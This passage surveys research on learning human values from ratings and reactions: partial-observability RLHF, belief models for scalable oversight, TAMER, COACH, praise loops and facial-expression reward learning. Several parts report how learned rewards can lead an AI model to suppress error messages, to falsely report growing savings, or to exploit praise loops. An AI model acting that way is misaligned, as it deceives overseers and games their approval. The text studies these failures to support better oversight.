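An obvious remedy is to give the learning software information about what the observers believe. If raters thought the robot was grasping the object, the software can then attribute their approval to grasping. Lang and colleagues found that even with this information, unlimited comparisons are sometimes not enough to determine what the raters value.

Suppose a daughter visits her father in a care home and finds him calm. He may be content, which is worth 8, or sedated, which is worth −2. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he is content, so his calm has an apparent value of $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 6$. Software can learn this value from her comparisons of calm visits with visits where he is visibly distressed, which are worth 0. But her comparisons would be the same if contentment were worth 5 and sedation 10, since $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2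 \times 10$ is also 6. The software could therefore infer those values instead, and it would then recommend sedating him.

In general, a value function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the observer's choices if and only if

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ meets two conditions. Its average under the observer's beliefs must be zero for every possible observation, and it must itself be a sum of rewards for individual states. In the care home, $G'$ is −3 for contentment and +12 for sedation, which average to zero at 80% and 20%. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. The constant is harmless, but the ambiguity can change which behaviour is best. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerned people whose way of turning values into behaviour is unknown. Here the software knows exactly how the observer turns values into choices, and the answer can still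 be missing.

The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the observer's choices reveal only an average of the values of these two cases. A value function that gives an enormous reward to successes with suppressed messages fits the data perfectly and would lead the assistant to hide its errors.

In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. The observer can't tell a silent success from a skipped installation, but the value of skipping is a sum of rewards for states that also occur in sequences the observer sees clearly. The software can work out that value first, then get the value of silent success from the average.

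More informative visits would help the daughter in the same way. If she sometimes finds her father chatting happily and is certain that he is content, the software learns that contentment is worth 8 and can then calculate that sedation must be worth −2. This calculation depends on the software's figure for her beliefs on the calm visits. A figure of 79% instead of the correct 80% gives about −1.5 for sedation, which is close. A figure of 70% gives about +1.3, which makes sedation look mildly good. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about the observer's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values. How small the errors about beliefs must be depends on how well the observations separate the possibilities.

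### A test with synthetic observers

Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on the four cases above: CUDA with a 50% and a 10% chance of success, and NumPy with a distrustful and a trusting observer. They simulated each observer by calculating its choice probabilities from the model's formula, so no person rated anything. One learner used ordinary RLHF, and the other was given the observer's exact beliefs.

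Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of the four cases. The learner that knew the observer's beliefs found it in three, but still hid errors in the CUDA case with a 50% chance of success, as expected from the remaining ambiguity. Ambiguity also remains in the CUDA case with a 10% chance, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The theory can therefore explain only the two NumPy successes. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some value functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, so knowing the observer's beliefs does not guarantee improvement.

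The test confirms that the method can work when its assumptions hold exactly. It doesn't show that anyone can find out what real observers believe, and those beliefs may differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't compute average values over every possible history, and that in a complex environment they form beliefs about only a few of its features. The model also assumes that the AI can't influence observers by telling them things. The theory therefore doesn't cover an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing, although that case seems especially worrying.

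Developers could avoid modelling observers' beliefs by combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on complete information. They could also let observers question the AI about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers reflect what it has represented internally.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replaced beliefs about complete histories with something closer to how people think. In their theory, an observer cares about certain features of what happened, such as whether a story is scary or a piece of code is secure. A *human belief model* contains:

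- the set of features the observer cares about;
- the extent to which each feature is really present in each possible course of events;
- the extent to which the observer *believes* each feature is present, given each possible observation;
- any restrictions on how the observer might value the features, such as two features having opposite values.

Let $R_i$ be the value the observer places on feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ its true strength and $\epsilon_i$ its believed strength. Then

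$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

Because the same $R_i$ appear in both sums, the software can use the ratings to work out how much the observer values each feature, then apply those values to what really happened.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child, Alice, who rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking ($a$), non-linear storytelling ($b$), scariness ($c$) and moral lessons ($d$). Her ratings give four equations:

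$$a + d = -3 \qquad b + d = 1 \qquad c + d = 0 \qquad 3b + 2d = 4$$

The only solution is $a = -2$, $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$. Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons, and the software can now score stories she has never read. If she hadn't rated the scary story, $c$ would be unknown. But if the researchers assumed that children value scariness and moral lessons in opposite ways, they could still infer $c = 1$ from $d = -1$.

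Errors of belief matter most when an observer never notices a feature. In another example, a reviewer rates four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. None of the ratings depends on how the reviewer values vulnerabilities, so a value function that *rewards* them fits as well as the correct one. Adding a fifth block, with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices, removes the ambiguity. The reviewer's misjudgment of the earlier block then no longer matters, provided the software accounts for the missed vulnerability.

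Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ambiguity vanishes. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the features that observers believe they see across the available observations. Observers have to notice each relevant kind of harm at least some of the time, but they don't have to understand everything. If relatives visit a care home only during the day and never suspect that a resident is lonely at night, we can't learn from their ratings how bad they would think that loneliness was. Even with a complete model, we would learn only the relatives' values, which may differ from the resident's.

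### Using a broader model than the true one

Researchers won't know exactly which features an observer has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. One model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the other can. If a covering model is also complete, the software can use it to infer the correct values even if the true model is unknown.

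Broadening a model to achieve coverage may add ambiguity, because a broader model is consistent with more explanations. Lang and Forré show this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The observer looks at the grid from below, so can't tell the upper row from the lower one, and cares only about how the hand and button are placed relative to each other, however the scene is rotated or mirrored. A broader model that tracks all sixteen arrangements covers the observer's model. It is also complete, as long as it requires rotated and mirrored arrangements to have equal value and allows only button presses to have nonzero value. Without the requirement of equal value, the model still covers the observer's model but is no longer complete. It could give +1 to a press in one arrangement and −1 to a press in its mirror image, and the observer's ratings would not count against this.

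A covering model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the values themselves. Lang and Forré note that a model with "goodness" as its single feature can always represent the observer correctly, but researchers could write it down only if they already knew how good everything is.

### A proposal for real systems

Their practical suggestion is to take the features from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Other research has found that many human concepts correspond to fairly simple patterns in the internal activity of such networks. Nobody would have to list the observer's features, provided that some weighted combination of the network's activity matches each of them. The procedure would be:

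1. Give the network only what the observer saw, and record its internal activity.
2. Fit a set of weights so that the weighted sum of this activity predicts the observer's ratings.
3. Give the network the complete record of what happened, and apply the same weights to get a score for training the AI.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may read the complete record while it learns to predict the ratings of someone who saw only part of it. The proposal removes this mismatch. In the care home example, the software would learn its weights from what relatives saw on their visits and then apply them to the full care records.

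This simple version requires that the network and the observer lack the same information. That is plausible if the information is absent from what both of them see, but not if the network understands what they see better than the observer does. If the network detects a vulnerability in the code that the reviewer's rating doesn't reflect, the weights will be wrong. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt can change a network's answers without changing its internal activity, and they cite studies in which that activity still revealed whether a statement was true when the network's answer was false.

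Step 3 has the opposite requirement, that the network understand what happened better than the observer did. It can't score a mathematical proof for correctness, for example, if it can't tell whether the proof is correct. If observers compare options instead of giving scores, their comparisons also leave an unknown constant, which in typical foundation models may not stay harmless when the weights are transferred from the partial view to the complete record.

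Lang and Forré report no experiments, so they have not tested whether a network can reproduce an observer's blind spots. They recommend starting with synthetic observers whose beliefs are known, varying how much is hidden from them, and comparing the results with ordinary RLHF. Researchers could also check whether a network prompted to think like a human evaluator registers the features that human evaluators believe are present. Lang and Forré's guarantee requires a model that covers the observer's beliefs exactly. They leave open how far off the inferred values would be if the model covered those beliefs only approximately, as any model of real people presumably would.

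## Experiments that train machines on people's ratings

The theories so far treat a rating as a report of how good an outcome looks to the observer. But someone who rates a machine while it learns may mean "better than last time" or "keep going". Researchers have studied this by having people train simple software agents with approval and disapproval. Most of these systems are now outdated, but the experiments are still informative because they recorded real people's feedback.

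### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches an agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, such as a Tetris board with a falling piece, and takes an action $a$, such as placing the piece. The software keeps a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that predicts the trainer's feedback, and repeats three operations:

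1. It collects any key presses since the last step. If there are none, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.
2. If there are some, it compares them with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in the current state.

In fast tasks, the agent has moved on before the trainer can react. Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit from each key press among recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each one. One of their tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A press at the end of a step then gives that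 step no credit, the step before it 25%, and the two before that 37.5% each.

Standard reinforcement learning also counts the rewards an action will lead to later. TAMER ignores them, because an attentive trainer has presumably considered an action's consequences before approving it.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving approval. The trainers did two practice runs each, and their agents then cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. An earlier system that learned from the game's own score had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other systems eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, the agents of 19 trainers did better on average over 20 attempts than a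 standard learning algorithm, though the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than a well-tuned version of it.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reviews several later extensions of TAMER. TAMER+RL adds the task's own reward to the trainer's feedback, and other versions use trainers' facial expressions as feedback. *Deep TAMER* (2017) models the trainer with a deep neural network. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play the video game Bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score. Chatbot developers have mostly replaced live approval of single actions with comparisons between finished answers.

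### Praise loops

A simpler design than TAMER would treat each approval as a reward and have the agent maximise the total. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people's feedback suits this kind of agent.

Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. Each dog started in the bottom left corner and was supposed to walk up the left side, then along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four squares were a garden, which it was supposed to avoid. Participants responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats). Scolding counted as −0.5, doing nothing as 0 and praise as +0.5.

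Suppose a trainer praises every correct move, scolds the dog for walking in the garden, and praises it for leaving. The dog can then walk in a circle:

| Move | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right, along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down, through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

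Each circuit earns 1. If the trainer gives treats at the door, walking straight to the house earns a total of 2.5 from three praises and the treats, and then the day ends. A dog with ten moves can walk one circuit and still reach the house, for a total of 3.5. With no limit on moves, a dog that maximises total reward never goes in.

The dog's best choice also depends on how much it values later rewards. If it discounts each further move by 5%, circling forever is worth about 3.7 and going straight in about 2.3. At 10%, circling is worth about 2.0 and going straight in about 2.1, so a dog that is impatient enough would go in.

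Most people give feedback that creates such loops. In the first experiment, 39 participants each judged 24 separate moves, and 36 of the participants produced at least one loop with a net positive reward. Their average total for the circuit in the table was +1.20. They also seemed to understand that dogs would like this, since 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. The results were similar when Ho and colleagues let other participants give only physical rewards and punishments, or only words.

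Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate. They argue that trainers use praise to tell the learner it has just done the right thing, and expect it to work out the intended behaviour. Fifteen participants fitted this description closely. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Most of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest of the route. But a dog that maximised their praise could walk back and forth on the path instead of going to the house.

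### Whether trainers correct the loops

A further experiment tested whether trainers start with generous praise and withdraw it once the learner has improved. In it, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's improvement was scripted, and on the last day it walked the circuit. The average total was still +0.67. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), the first report of this work, found that 24 of the 37 trainers gave a positive total. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the circuit. The average then fell to 0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero, although trainers still praised the individual correct moves.

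Scripted dogs can't exploit praise, so Ho and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with 180 participants, in which learning algorithms controlled the dogs or children. Some algorithms maximised reward, and others treated feedback as a signal of which action was correct. All of them learned to stay on the path, but participants were much more successful at getting the second type into the house. The reward-maximising type tended to stay outside and collect praise.

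Ho and colleagues also simulated a trainer that gave a large reward at the house and punished moves into the garden or backwards along the path. This feedback taught every type of learner the whole task, so people failed because of the feedback they gave. The experimenters had told participants that a bonus depended on the learner's final performance, yet participants didn't reduce their praise more for learners that exploited it than for other learners. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to algorithms that planned ahead, which were better at maximising reward.

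These were short sessions with imaginary pupils, and people who trained a real dog for months might notice the problem and adapt. But evidence about receiving punishment also supports the interpretation that people use feedback to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to be as effective as a harmful one. An AI system that maximises people's approval could therefore do badly even if every approval was sincere and well informed.

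### Approval that depends on the agent's habits

TAMER avoids praise loops because it considers only the immediate feedback. But it assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone themselves doubted this. They suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did test it, also with a virtual dog. It had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated the first step of this route on a scale from −50 to 50:

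| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People therefore approved of the step if it was an improvement and disapproved otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" conditions was not statistically significant, but both differed clearly from "bad".

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the *advantage*, a quantity from reinforcement learning. For an agent whose current habits are described by a policy $\pi$, it is

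$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and then acting as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected value of acting as usual from now on. A positive advantage means the action is better than what the agent usually does.

Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 6 and the good route 10. A dog that always takes the bad route tries the alright one, and the trainer gives it +6. Once the alright route has become a habit, the dog tries the good one and gets +4, because 10 is only 4 better than 6. Software that records these numbers as fixed rewards ranks the alright route above the good one, even though the trainer knows which route is best and has made no mistake.

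### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to interpret feedback in this relative way. After an action that receives feedback $f$, it changes the policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely, so positive feedback makes it more common and negative feedback makes it rarer. In the example, +6 moves the dog from the bad route towards the alright one, and +4 then moves it on towards the good one. The algorithm never needs to compare 6 with 4. If the feedback really equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

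A demonstration with a small wheeled robot shows how the two approaches differ. The robot was supposed to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught TAMER to stay by giving many rapid rewards, then taught it to drive forward when the cylinder was alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

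The reward was smaller than TAMER's model had predicted, so the model lowered its prediction for staying. For instance, if the model predicted 5 for staying and 4 for driving, a reward of 1 might lower the prediction for staying to 3, below the prediction for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

COACH learned five behaviours on this robot in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. But the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and used training strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that COACH works with a skilled trainer, but weak evidence about how it works with ordinary users.

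*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combined COACH with deep neural networks. It found that allowing just over a second for the trainers' delay was successful, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues had allowed about 0.2 seconds. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant called E-COACH converges when feedback equals the advantage.

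### How well the advantage describes people

People's feedback matches the advantage only roughly. When a dog repeats its usual alright route, the advantage is zero, but participants gave −18.3, apparently because they also compared the route with the correct one. A dog that has behaved perfectly for a week should likewise get no praise for another correct move, but Ho and colleagues' participants still gave some.

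Praise loops are another departure from the advantage. Leave out discounting, and suppose that each action leads to a definite next state $s'$ and has a true reward $r$. The advantage of an action is then

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = r + V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)$$

If the dog walks in a circle and its habits don't change on the way, every $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only the sum of the true rewards. A circuit through the flowerbeds has no real benefit, so its exact advantages could not add up to a positive total. To match them, trainers would have to penalize the dog for losing progress as much as they rewarded it for making that progress, but real trainers penalize it too little.

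To give exact advantages, the trainer would also need to know the agent's habits. People seem fairly good at judging these. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, participants' ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

This matters for value learning because a rating may reflect a change when the software needs to measure a current level. Suppose a daughter approves of a care system's schedule for her father because last month's was worse. If the software treats her approval as a measure of his well-being, it will overestimate how well he is doing. The size of this error changes as the system improves. Having her compare two schedules at the same time should help, because their shared baseline cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparing whole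 clips should also expose praise loops, since a rater who sees one dog circling and another entering the house would presumably choose the second.

### Trainers who already know the goal

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the agent should learn and usually told the trainer. Knox and Stone instructed trainers to aim for the highest game score, then used that score to measure success. Ho and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the task correctly before starting. This is a sensible way to study how people convey a goal, but it doesn't show whether the trainers could have discovered what someone else wanted, because they didn't have to.

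The *Deep TAMER* result has the same limitation. People could train an agent to bowl better than they did because they could recognise a good throw even if they couldn't make one. A relative watching a patient rest quietly has no score to check, and may not recognise that the patient is having a good day.

The outcomes also did not affect anyone outside the experiment. The closest case is one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, in which participants had to teach Alex, a fictional four-year-old boy who likes playing in mud, to keep off a white carpet that was difficult to clean. The lesson serves whoever cleans the carpet, and nobody asked what would be good for Alex.

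Ho and colleagues asked participants to judge what the dogs would prefer, and answers to some questions varied widely. When asked whether a dog would accept one shock followed by one biscuit or would rather have nothing, 16 participants chose the shock and biscuit, 16 chose nothing and 7 thought the dog would have no preference. Since the dogs weren't real, there was no way to find out who was right.

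## Experiments that train machines on faces and other reactions

Most of Knox and Stone's trainers stopped pressing keys by the fifth game of Tetris, although many may have kept wincing at bad moves. Such reactions take the observer no effort, and they continue even when nobody is trying to teach. Hibbard wanted to base superintelligent machines on them, but most experiments so far have used small tasks and a few dozen people.

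### How EMPATHIC learns from faces

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the most complete attempt to infer rewards from facial expressions. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Each viewer started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end. The researchers told viewers only that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes", so that they wouldn't try to teach the taxi with their faces.

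The taxi drove badly on purpose. After each pickup or crash, its program chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it sometimes switched target on the way. This gave viewers plenty to react to. Since their pay followed the taxi's score, the researchers also knew what each event was worth to them, and could use those values as labels for the recordings. The method then works as follows:

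1. Software measures the movements of the viewer's facial muscles and head in each frame of video.
2. A neural network takes a short stretch of these measurements and estimates the probability that the taxi has just received +6, −1 or −5. During training, the researchers adjust the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual rewards.
3. For a new session, the software considers all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object. After each event, it multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's probability for the reward which that assignment predicts.

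For example, suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and, from the viewer's face, the network assigns probabilities of 20% to +6, 50% to −1 and 30% to −5. This most favors assignments in which a roadblock costs $1. One ambiguous face changes little, but the effects multiply over the many events in a session.

The network receives no information about the taxi or the map, so in principle the researchers can apply the same mapping to a different task, as long as people react similarly to that task.

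### What the faces revealed

Before relying on a network, six of the researchers watched the viewers' faces beside a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what each object was, then ranked the three objects by value. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. The researchers averaged 0.209, so they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order. The p-value was 0.078, so luck could plausibly explain the result. The best of the six averaged 0.569, well above chance even after a correction for testing six people, and another did worse than guessing.

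The trained network ranked the objects better than chance in sessions not used for training (p = 0.0024). The researchers had also labelled smiles, frowns, nods and other gestures by hand, and had trained the network to predict these labels along with the rewards. Without training on the gesture labels, the result was weaker but still better than chance (p = 0.0207).

Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods to follow good ones. Smiles were common but had no strong relation to either. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, which would have been a mistake in this experiment.

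Viewers' reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 also looked very similar. In another test, the researchers had the software start with a high probability on the wrong assignment and checked whether the recordings could correct it. Swapping the two kinds of crash was the hardest error to correct. A system with this weakness might learn what people dislike but not how strongly, and decisions involving risk depend on that strength.

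Cui and colleagues also tried to predict the advantage of each action from people's faces. MacGlashan and colleagues had compared the same quantity with people's deliberate feedback. On new data, the network did no better than always guessing the average. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because a face barely changes between one move and the next, while the advantage can change a lot. It therefore remains unclear whether facial expressions, like key presses, reflect improvement more than quality.

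The software also worked live. The researchers trained the network on all their taxi recordings and let it steer the taxi while ten new people watched. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one that drove at random. In seven, the software ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best driving, but that probability was high in only three.

In another task, 14 of the original viewers watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers used the network they had trained on the taxi task to score how positive the viewers looked, then averaged the scores for each of eight arm movements. The resulting ranking correlated with the true one at 0.70 (p = 0.034). This is encouraging evidence that a mapping can transfer between tasks, although eight movements is a small sample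 and the network had already trained on these viewers' faces.

### Whose money was at stake

The pay rule made the experiment possible, but it also gave the observers a stake in the outcome. When the taxi hit a parked car, the 17 observers lost their own money, and their faces showed how they felt about the loss. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a disinterested observer, such as a nurse who watches a patient try a new routine.

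The ten people in the live sessions are a partial exception, because they were unpaid friends of the researchers, who tested them informally at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their sessions are slight evidence that the mapping still works without a financial stake. But nobody else gained or lost anything when the taxi crashed, so the observers' faces could not have revealed an affected person's values. A better test would pay one person according to the taxi's score and film another person's reactions.

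Telling people that their expressions will be used can also make those expressions easier to interpret. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2021) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors used TAMER's approval and disapproval keys while a camera filmed them, and a neural network then predicted from their faces which key they had pressed. It was right 66% of the time for visitors in the ordinary condition. Telling visitors that their expressions would help to train the agent raised this to 70%, making the training a competition raised it to 73%, and doing both raised it to 78%.

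In simulations, agents that learned only from the network's guesses did only slightly better than agents that received random feedback, except in the condition with both changes. There they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the positive or negative key presses themselves. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy partly to exaggerated expressions. A posed smile is closer to a rating than to a reaction, so the method worked best when the expressions were least spontaneous.

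### Bystanders who watch things go wrong

Bystanders have much less at stake. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, asked people online to watch 46 short videos while their webcams filmed them. In 40 of the videos, a person or robot fails at a task (for example, a drone flies into a grill), and in the other six they succeed. The dataset has 2,452 recordings of 54 people. The researchers excluded another 55 people who watched too few videos or whose recordings were unusable.

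They then trained a small neural network to look at a single frame of someone's face and decide whether it showed a reaction to a failure. To do this they needed a label for every frame, and they tried three methods:

- **By hand.** Two researchers marked the frames in which 12 of the participants visibly reacted, whether or not the failure had happened yet.
- **By video.** Every frame from six of the failure videos counted as a reaction, and every frame from the six successful ones as neutral.
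- **By time.** Frames from before the moment of failure counted as neutral, and frames from after it as reactions.

| Labels | Precision, same people in training and test | Result for unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 95.7% | no better than chance |
| By video | 95.1% | 63.65% on average |
| By time | 90.0% | no better than chance |

Precision is the share of the network's alarms that were correct. The high figures come from a test in which the network had already trained on other frames of the same people. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a network can score well by recognising a particular person in a particular pose. The figures for unseen people are a much better guide to how it would do with strangers, but they come from only four people, tested one at a time. The best result was 85.70%.

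A later test on unseen people also gave discouraging results. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) organised the competition described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, using recordings of 45 participants and keeping nine of them for the test. Their baseline network had a balanced accuracy of 0.504. This measure averages the accuracy on failures and the accuracy on successes, so guessing gives 0.5. The network labelled nearly everything a failure, which was usually correct because about 87% of the test videos showed one. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition.

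Another part of the competition used videos that stop before the outcome. The 29 participants had predicted whether each scene would end well or badly, and the software had to infer their predictions from their faces. Given one face from someone who predicted a good ending and one from someone who predicted a bad ending, the baseline network would tell which was which about 56% of the time. Lang and Forré's theory requires a description of what observers believe. Faces would be an easy source for one, but this result suggests that they don't yet reveal much about those beliefs.

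Even a perfect detector of failures wouldn't measure how bad they were. Bremers and colleagues noticed that some participants smiled and laughed, others looked worried, and some never reacted. Suppose a man falls off a ladder and two bystanders laugh while a third looks alarmed. All three may have understood that something went wrong, but their reactions give conflicting evidence of whether he is hurt, and he might be the only one who knows. The study's labels came from the videos and the bystanders, so it can't show whether these reactions tracked the harm to the people in the videos.

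### Whether anyone can read a face

Barrett and colleagues raised a more general objection in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), which argues that facial movements don't reliably indicate emotions. Cui and colleagues accept much of this. They cite research in which a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and other work that treats expressions as tools for influencing people. On that view, the same expression can mean different things depending on who is present.

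A robot that makes coffee provides a good illustration. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left one in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed 49 people who used it. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned, and people visibly reacted to all but one. The reactions themselves were much less distinctive:

| Signal | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions with it outside errors |
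|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, so they aren't strictly comparable. But a smile is a poor sign of success here. A grimace is a good sign of an error, but about four in five errors drew no grimace, so the software can't treat a lack of grimacing as approval. People also reacted to one another, to passers-by and to their phones. Some who had seen the robot fail earlier reacted when it succeeded, because by then they expected it to fail.

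People also took about 19 seconds, on average, to react after an error first became visible, and the delays varied widely. In the taxi experiment, most reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Software that used such a short window for the coffee robot would attribute many reactions to something the robot did after the error.

Defenders of the method can reply that it doesn't require facial expressions to mean the same thing in everyone. EMPATHIC learns which movements go with which rewards in a given setting, without labeling emotions, and researchers can fit such a mapping to one person. For *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed 25 people from below with small infrared cameras on a neckband while they watched videos of failures and successes. When tested on people who weren't in its training data, a network detected reactions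 to failure with 65.8% accuracy. Always answering "no failure" would have scored about 58%, because that was the share of neutral frames. When the researchers instead trained a network on 5% of a person's own data, its accuracy on the rest was 84.7%.

This result supports the reply, but probably overstates how well a personal mapping would work in practice. The researchers chose the 5% at random from the same recordings they used for the test, so the network trained on moments close to the ones it had to classify. They didn't check whether the network would still work a week later, or with a different kind of event.

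A personal mapping also needs labelled examples. Cui and colleagues got theirs from a pay rule, and Parreira and colleagues knew which videos showed failures. For a patient with advanced dementia, a carer would have to say which moments were good, and any bias in the carer's judgement would become part of the mapping. The objection is therefore strongest for the people who could benefit most from having their faces read.

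### Letting the robot ask

A robot can respond to an unreliable reaction by asking the person a question. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. If a person's face or words suggested an error while the arm was moving, or within three seconds afterwards, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said yes, the software temporarily became less sensitive to their face. People could also report errors at any time.

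Of the 28 participants, 14 used this robot and 14 used one that relied entirely on their reports. The robot that asked questions detected 38.5% of the errors in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task through people's reactions, and people reported the rest. It also learned of errors about two seconds sooner on average than the other robot. One participant hadn't planned to mention a mistake, doubting that the robot could fix it, but admitted it when the robot asked.

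This design seems much safer than converting a face into a reward. A misread smile leads to one unnecessary question, and the participants tolerated such questions surprisingly well. But the design depends on having someone who can answer. If that person is an observer, the answer is another observer's judgement, subject to the same biases as any other.

### From an emotion to a desire

The experiments above connect faces to rewards or failures without explaining why a person reacts. An alternative is to infer from the reaction what the person must have wanted. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, point out that software can often classify an expression but can't infer the inner state behind it. If someone is joyful after buying ice cream, an observer who knows that buying ice cream leads to having it can infer that the person wanted some.

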